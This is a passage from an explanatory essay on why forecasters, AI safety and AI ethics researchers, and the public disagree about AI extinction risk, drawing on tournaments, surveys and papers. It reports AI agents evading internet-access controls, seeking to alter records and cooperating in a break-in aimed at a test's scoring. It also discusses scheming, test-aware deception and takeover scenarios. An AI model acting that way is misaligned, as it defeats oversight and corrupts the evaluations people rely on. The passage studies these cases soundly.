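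The question about METR brought the groups closer together than any other question, though not by much. Its effect is clearest in two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Together, they thought there was roughly a one in five chance that METR would find the abilities. On average, they could expect a gap of about 21.5 points in 2030, about 5% smaller than before.

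So the gap would probably narrow because nothing alarming happened and the worried became a little calmer, rather than because both sides moved toward each other. Some concerned participants even said a positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean somebody was testing AI well enough to catch the danger in time.

The hacks of 2026 don't settle this question. OpenAI's agents got around controls on their internet access and looked for ways to alter records, but the answer also depends on whether AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off, all outside a test. A sceptic who said in 2023 that real demonstrations would change her mind could reasonably say in late 2026 that she has seen part of such a demonstration.

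Results that get a lot of publicity often had little effect on either group's forecasts. Sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematics problems by 2030 than the concerned group did, but neither group thought this would be strong evidence about the risk of extinction. Faster economic growth would not have changed either group's median estimate. This helps explain why headlines about mathematics or the economy haven't ended the argument.

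The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if three of five well-known alignment researchers, one of them Paul Christiano, halved theirs. Most of the sceptics who answered this question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. One said these researchers thought very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no clear reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

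There is also a mathematical reason why early evidence could change estimates so little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is a 20% chance she will put it at 1% by 2030, because that possibility alone would make her estimate today at least 0.2%. Someone with a very low estimate therefore has to expect that new evidence will probably leave it very low. She can still be wrong, in which case the evidence will surprise her.

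### Different expectations of the next thousand years

The sceptics in this project also expected AI to become very capable. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Of the three doubts, they mostly held the one about danger, or at least about how soon it would come.

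When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people for a long time, as driving did after the first self-driving cars appeared. They also thought that acting in the physical world would be harder for AI than reasoning, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

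The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe drop in human well-being over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, with a median of 35%, and only 1% after 2200. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100 and 20% after 2200.

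A thousand-year forecast is even less reliable than one for 2100, so the agreement may not mean much. But it makes it harder to say that these sceptics think AI risk is hype. One of them called the risk of extinction "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another said a 1% risk is high.

The remaining gap before 2100 is also wide for catastrophes that many people could survive. The medians were 32% and 1% for an event in which AI was used to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

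Rosenberg and colleagues think that differences in worldview that go beyond AI partly explain the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted a great deal of evidence before believing that humanity would come to a sudden end. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans spread to new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted until something in the real world confirmed them.

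Both starting points are reasonable. Most years resemble the year before, so a forecaster who expects little change will avoid many foolish predictions, but she will miss the rare occasions when something entirely new happens. The extinction of mammoths is a real precedent for a clever species wiping out others, but mammoths didn't design people, test them or train them to be helpful. The two groups disagree about which comparison fits AI, and we can't tell from a forecasting record on 214-day questions who is better at choosing between them.

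### Who was right about AI progress

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score some of the forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
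|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The biggest surprise was in the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030.

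These results are a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had been 50-50 on which group better understood the pace of AI should therefore have moved to about 79% in favour of the experts. The other three results also favour the experts, but they aren't three more independent reasons to trust them, because all four would follow if language models improved faster than people expected.

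The experts' advantage disappeared when FRI looked at all the questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between the groups could easily have been luck. The experts made larger mistakes than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

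Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which made the experts less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. If so, the AI results don't prove that AI experts have special insight into their subject, because they may have been optimists in a field that happened to advance quickly. But the climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so one group's mistakes are only weak evidence about the other.

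Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also predict no extinction every year, including any year in which one occurred.

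The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risk by 2100. Neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can therefore use this evidence to claim that the best forecasters agree with them. The test was weak, because skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at predicting what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

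More of the forecasting questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book about superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected him not to.

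### What surviving until 2030 would show

Time will do less to settle the argument than many people assume. Reaching 2036 safely would be only slight evidence against Hubinger's 10% forecast, and reaching 2030 safely would be even weaker evidence against the concerned group's 20% forecast.

Suppose the concerned group's 20% is correct and the risk is the same every year from the start of 2023 until 2100. Humanity then has about a 99.7% chance of getting through any one year and about a 98% chance of reaching 2030. On the sceptics' figure of 0.12%, the chance of reaching 2030 is 99.99%. Dividing 99.99% by 98% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. If humanity reaches 2030, a listener who started out equally confident in both groups should therefore become 50.5% confident in the sceptics.

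She wouldn't learn much more by waiting until the end of the century. The chance of surviving until 2100 is 99.88% on the sceptics' forecast and 80% on the other, so survival would raise her confidence in the sceptics only to about 56%.

The result changes if someone puts most of the risk in the next few years. Suppose a forecaster also gives 20% by 2100 but places 15 of those 20 points before 2030. If 2030 arrives safely, the likelihood ratio is still only about 1.18, but her own estimate for the rest of the century should drop from 20% to about 6%, because the period she thought most dangerous has passed. If she had spread the same 20% evenly, it would have dropped only to about 18%. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance of catastrophe before 2030, a safe 2030 would also give the listener stronger evidence, since it would be twice as probable on the sceptics' view as on the forecaster's.

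People who warn about AI should therefore say how they think the risk is spread over time, as well as how large it is. Many in the concerned group probably put most of it after 2030, since their median year for AI displacing humans was 2045. If so, it would be unfair to say they were wrong just because no catastrophe had happened by 2030. But someone who warned of extinction "before the end of the decade" should not repeat the same number in 2031 without acknowledging that the deadline has passed.

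Forecasters can also predict the steps before a catastrophe. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The early chapters describe how quickly AI agents improve at coding and AI research, so readers can compare them with events long before anyone could test the ending. But a scenario that gets the pace right may still be wrong about what powerful AI would do. The tournament's results on AI progress are likewise good evidence about the first claim in the chain, that AI will become far more capable, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

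### Whether to put a number on it

If nobody can check these forecasts, it may seem better not to make them. Big Technology's complaint that p(doom) is guesswork expressed as a percentage applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% as much as to Hubinger's 10%.

The tournament itself provided some evidence for this view. FRI also surveyed members of the public, and their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. People asked for a percentage probably think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people asked for odds may think of rare events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Answers that depend so heavily on wording can hardly be considered beliefs that people have thought through. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect would be weaker among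 experts, who had mostly formed views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That sounds reasonable, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, makes the deeper criticism that a single probability suits randomness, as with dice, but our uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. In its example, a die has a star on one side and perhaps on three others. The evidence supports a one in six chance of rolling a star, since only one star is certain, but doesn't rule out a chance as high as four in six. CSET would report both numbers, calling the first "belief" and the second "plausibility".

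This may explain some of the gap between the two groups of eleven. The sceptics wanted demonstrations before they raised their estimates, while the concerned gave weight to dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated but nobody could rule out. If so, the groups were partly answering different questions. That can't fully explain the gap, because they shared a definition of catastrophe and had two months to notice the mismatch.

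Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, defended numerical forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that decision-makers already rely on forecasts they don't state. A congressional hearing on AI risk rests on the assumption that the risk is large enough to matter, but the speakers seldom say how large they think it is. Once experts and superforecasters have published their forecasts, a senator can say that she is more worried than they are and explain what they missed. Karger granted that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong.

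His point holds even for people who refuse to give a number. An official might have to decide whether to adopt a safety rule that would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe. If she would spend $10 trillion to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. If she rejects the rule because nobody can know the risk, she has acted as if it were below 0.2%. She would have made the same decision using the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, but then others could have challenged the estimate.

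Even with CSET's two numbers, she has to choose how cautious to be. If belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 20%, the rule fails by the first number and passes easily by the second. But she can see from the range that the choice is about caution, which a single figure of 1% or 2% would have hidden.

She might try to avoid choosing a side by combining the forecasts. This has some support, because the median of all the forecasts in the tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But when forecasts are this far apart, the result depends heavily on how she combines them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. If she averages the odds geometrically, a common method among forecasters that gives very low estimates more influence, she gets 1.7%. Either figure fairly describes what the two groups think on average.

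## How expert communities form opposed views

No expert can repeat every experiment or check every argument, so each has to decide whose work to trust, and experts in different circles trust different people. The experts in the forecasting tournament were far more likely than the superforecasters to have been to an effective altruist meeting, so the two groups had probably heard about AI from different people before they made their forecasts.

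### Who counts as an expert

Social scientists call a group an epistemic community if its members share methods, standards of evidence and trusted sources. Such a group is productive because members can build on each other's results without redoing the work. But if they all make the same mistake, nobody in the group is likely to notice.

A community also has to decide whom to ignore. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this effort to separate real from false expertise "boundary work". One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who stressed that science was practical when comparing it with religion and theoretical when comparing it with engineering.

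AI safety and AI ethics are two communities that study the harms of AI. AI safety grew out of writing about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and focuses on loss of control and catastrophe. AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and on technology's effects on society, and focuses on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects what the two communities say about each other. Critics in AI ethics have called the fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, while people in AI safety have called worries about bias politically one-sided "pet issues". Both criticisms are boundary work, because they dismiss the other side's research without examining it.

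Experts disagree even about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. This would include a study of racial bias in police software. But many people in the field describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which would exclude that study. Funders who want to support "AI safety" have to choose between these meanings, and their choice affects which researchers get money.

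The communities also disagree about evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that most AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system will never do. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for a translation program, but useless if the failures could include the end of civilisation. Navaie concludes that alignment research needs unusually strict checking. Yet none of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, which is awkward for a field that asks for more rigour than its neighbours. One person reading ten papers can't establish much, however, and the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%.

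### A survey of 111 AI experts

To find out which beliefs divide the experts, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 took part. Most of those he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding him. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

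The experts rated nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. In the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters group beliefs rather than experts, and the average academic was close to the middle on most of the statements.

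In the survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the main text of the paper). This is less of a consensus about the risk than it sounds, because 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the experts therefore agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, just as an architect can think people worry too much about fires and still want every building to have fire exits.

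Nine out of ten people Field contacted didn't answer the survey about AI safety, and concerned people may also have been more willing to answer it. Of those who answered, 42% said artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field ran the survey before the rapid progress of 2026, so fewer might say so now.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For instance, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Those who knew less were less concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

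Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it, but the effect in his figures is modest at best. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

It's also unclear whether learning these terms makes people worry about AI or worried people are more likely to learn them. As with the Future of Life Institute's test of AI knowledge, people who were already worried may have read more. Or a researcher could take a job at a safety organisation and pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues. People who were worried about AI came up with most of these terms, so testing whether someone knows them partly tests whether they belong to that community.

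The most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could argue the reverse, that people may worry because they don't understand how AI works. This explanation is as plausible as Field's and has the same problem.

Field ran one direct test. Each participant read a short text, chosen at random from four, and rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this step, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Participants also read for only five minutes, which is a poor test of how years of reading affect people's views.

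The sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk for two months could state the case for it accurately and still weren't convinced. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why a busy engineer has never worried about AI, but it doesn't explain these forecasters' scepticism.

### Money, friends and forums

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members, drawing on its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and goes to work at a company that builds language models. Each step is sensible, but by the end her colleagues and the writers she reads all start from the belief that AI could end humanity,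 and she may rarely meet an informed person who doubts it.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which shut down within a year when his company went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder today. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. METR, whose time horizons both sides cite, has hired former Coefficient Giving staff, and METR's founder came from a leading AI company.

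The community also has its own places to publish. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong, a public forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where new members have to earn the trust of existing ones. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

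Critics worry that such a group will mistake its own agreement for evidence. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", meaning AI that secretly works against its developers, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and tended to see it in ambiguous gestures. A researcher who expects AI to scheme could make the same mistake with ambiguous text.

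The community's defenders have good answers to some of this. For years most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so people who cared about it had to find their own funding and publish their own work. Ordinary publishing is also slow, while Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. And the community tolerates criticism, since Coefficient Giving, as Transformer's main funder, helped pay for the publication's article about the community's insularity.

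These answers explain why the community is insular, but its members could still be making the same mistakes. Agreement among ten safety researchers who read the same forum is weaker evidence than it seems, as are several warnings from one company. One outside laboratory repeating the experiment would provide stronger evidence.

### The charge of ideology

Some critics go further and say that AI safety is based on a bad ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres made this case in a 2024 paper, which the institute presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which seeks to improve humans through technology; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements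 inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that their ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics.

Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that those who dream of a perfect future can easily neglect people whom technology is hurting now, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for that harm.

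Bristow and colleagues report two replies. One is that the acronym lumps together quite different ideas. The other is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Norbert Wiener worried about how to control machines decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed, so the fear can't depend on either.

The critique also explains the wish to build superintelligence better than it explains the fear of it. Yudkowsky, for example, hopes that superintelligence will one day help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun dies, and Gebru and Torres describe that hope fairly accurately. But he also wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence, because he thinks nobody knows how to control it. He could be right about that even if his hope of settling space is foolish.

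Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology, which is that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Navaie, who wants to improve alignment research, concedes that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is safe. Engineers can test a system for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, so Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems of that kind instead. Their proposal is close in practice to what Yudkowsky wants, although they think his movement is a large part of the problem.

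### The critics' own networks

The questions raised about AI safety's funding, social ties and forums also apply to the people who raise them. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, which have their own political commitments. That is far less than Coefficient Giving spends, but a small field can also be insular. Researchers in AI ethics have their own conferences and share assumptions about power and inequality. Much less is known about how they recruit and persuade each other than about how people in AI safety do, perhaps because the scholars who study such networks tend to be closer to AI ethics.

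AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with each other and ethics researchers 68.2%, so by this measure ethics researchers are nearly as insular as the safety researchers they criticise. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the two fields counts against both of them but appears only once in the total.

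The separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is real but not extreme. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors and found that 16.9% of the possible pairs of one researcher from each field were connected within five steps. If the field labels had been assigned at random, the figure would have been 21.5%. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people hold the fields together. With random labels the figure would still have been about 53%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any research network write many papers. About half of the authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

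Researchers can ignore a field's ideas without avoiding its members, so the content of their papers also matters. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both. They then used the scores to assign each paper to one of four forms of engagement.

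| Form of engagement | What it means | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Mentioning both sets of concerns but avoiding the disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
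| Critical bridging | Facing the disagreements while working on shared problems | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Open hostility was rare in the papers, though it may be more common on social media, which the study didn't cover. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics.

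A low score can't establish disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. A paper on bias in facial recognition has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. They agreed more after reading the model's reasons and changing some of their own scores, so the final agreement wasn't fully independent.

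Researchers who do meet may find that they disagree less about the risks than about how to study them. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each of the survey's four risks was, including human extinction and biased decisions. But technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than researchers who study AI's social setting did. One technical researcher suspected that interviews and similar evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Most participants had come through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so they were probably friendlier to each other than most researchers in the two fields.

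### AI as a normal technology

Not everyone who doubts the extinction warnings belongs to the AI ethics community. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*, which became the best-known statement of another view. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so doesn't require drastic measures or a scientific breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

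In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to notice problems and fix them.

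They also think that intelligence isn't the same as power. An AI system can act only through the access people give it, so they want to limit that access, monitor what the system does and build in ways to stop it, as engineers already do with other software and machinery. They put less faith in making the model itself safe. A model asked to write a polite business email has no way to detect whether the email will be used for fraud, but an email filter or a bank may be able to.

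People who worry about superintelligence reply that AI, unlike electricity, might try to get around its safeguards. If it can plan, deceive and improve itself, the slow spread of earlier inventions may be a poor guide, and one badly guarded system could be enough for a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this treats AI as a separate species instead of a tool, which is almost exactly how Field's two clusters differ.

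The Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares the two views to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. The essay says a worldview includes assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence and values, all of which support one another. This helps explain why a single good argument seldom changes anyone's mind. The title is unfair, though, because it applies the word "worldview" to only one side, while the essay says both sides have one.

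### One break-in, two explanations

Two people can learn the same facts about the break-in at Hugging Face and keep their opinions. Suppose Nora thinks AI is a normal technology, Sam thinks it could escape human control, and both have read the reports by OpenAI and METR.

Nora thinks a careless company had a familiar kind of accident. She would expect trouble from any powerful machine run that way, and she thinks the remedy is tighter access, better monitoring and legal liability. Sam sees the same incident as hundreds of agents working together on something they recognised as out of bounds. He had expected capable systems to treat human rules as obstacles, and he thinks these agents did.

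Neither Nora nor Sam is being stupid. Nora thought a careless accident was likely, Sam thought a disobedient agent was likely, and the break-in involved both. Each would have assigned something like it a fairly high probability, so it gives little reason to favor one view over the other.

Each of them finds some of the details harder to explain. Nora has to account for the agents' cooperation, because a faulty machine doesn't usually recruit other machines. She can say that the agents were all working on similar tests and had found a place to exchange messages, which is true but makes AI seem less like electricity. Sam has to account for the agents' limited aims, which mostly concerned a test's scoring, and for the good record of OpenAI's ordinary coding agents. He can predict that more capable systems will have larger aims, but the break-in doesn't confirm that.

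Both could keep explaining away evidence forever. If Nora puts every incident down to bad engineering, no incident can count against her view. Sam can dismiss a passed test in a similar way, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Navaie even says that a passed test may be evidence of deception. That can happen, but Sam can't dismiss every passed test this way. If he would worry more after a model failed a test, he has to worry at least slightly less after it passes.

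Nora would find it harder to explain an escape from a company that had followed all her recommendations. She could no longer blame carelessness if the company's agents had little access and were monitored by outside experts, but still got out and kept running for months while competent people tried to stop them. She would also have to reconsider her view if AI took over most scientific research within two or three years, because her view depends on institutions changing slowly enough to adapt.

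Good behaviour in a laboratory wouldn't be enough to convince Sam. But suppose agents much more capable than today's had years of real opportunities to take money or computing power, and outside investigators found that they hadn't tried. Suppose also that researchers could examine a new model's inner workings and predict, correctly every time, how it would act in situations it had never met. Sam could still say that the models were waiting until they were stronger, but he would have to explain how they were hiding their plans from a method that had never been wrong.

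## Which messages change minds, and why concern stays a low priority

A quarter of the American voters in Jain's poll thought AI would probably end humanity but left it off their list of the two most important issues. Campaigners who want governments to act therefore can't rely only on convincing more people that the danger is real. They also need to know why people who are already convinced give it such a low priority.

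Concern may stay a low priority because most people think extinction would be terrible but is improbable. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be the highest priority. Someone who holds both views can consistently put the cost of living first. But this can't explain Jain's quarter, since anyone who calls extinction likely presumably puts the chance above 30%.

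AI is also becoming a higher priority. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes a poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. Most respondents said that life had become less affordable and that things in America were "rigged for the elite", so they may have been thinking of jobs and prices rather than extinction.

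### Death, distance and personal experience

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests psychological reasons why extinction warnings haven't produced a mass movement. People underestimate exponential growth, avoid thinking about death, and have trouble engaging with a danger unlike anything in their own lives, according to the paper.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They argue that people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and to beliefs that give life meaning. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their beliefs more strongly, for example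 by judging a critic of their country more harshly.

Hundreds of published experiments reported effects like this, but a large attempt to repeat a well-known one failed. Many Labs 4, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, tested about 1,550 people at 17 laboratories and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that the project hadn't followed its own plan for sample sizes, and that some of the data showed the effect when they left out the smallest samples. The theory may be right in some form, but it's too uncertain to be a large part of the explanation.

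Even if it is right, it predicts that people will cling to what they already believe. That doesn't clearly mean they will ignore warnings about AI, because someone who already distrusts technology companies could become more worried.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also suggest that reminders of death are a minor obstacle. They say the AI story that gripped the public most was the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Few stories remind parents of death more sharply, yet Google searches for "AI regulation" rose after his death became news in August 2025, having stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park.

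They also praise *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for changing public opinion. They explain that its viewers knew about the bombing of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, the film worked because the danger was familiar, and the reminder of death didn't put viewers off.

Psychologists have better evidence for the importance of personal reference, but it concerns memory. Many experiments have confirmed the self-reference effect, in which people remember a word better if they have asked themselves whether it describes them. It doesn't follow that people rank political issues by how much those issues affect their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects opinion about AI.

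Some poll results fit the idea. Voters in Jain's poll opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion, because polls didn't show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

A danger can also be too abstract to picture even when it is personal. Extinction would kill the listener and her children, but nobody has seen it happen, and most images of it come from films. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the idea seem like entertainment.

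### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages people find most motivating. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times.

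Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children were close behind and more consistent. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, which is useful because respondents who rate messages one at a time tend to like nearly all of them. But it only ranks the themes against each other, so one of the six would come last even if all of them moved people to act. Respondents didn't have to sign anything, and the survey didn't measure whether any message changed their beliefs about AI.

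Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might have raised the extinction theme's score too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which again suggests that the prospect of mass death isn't what puts people off.

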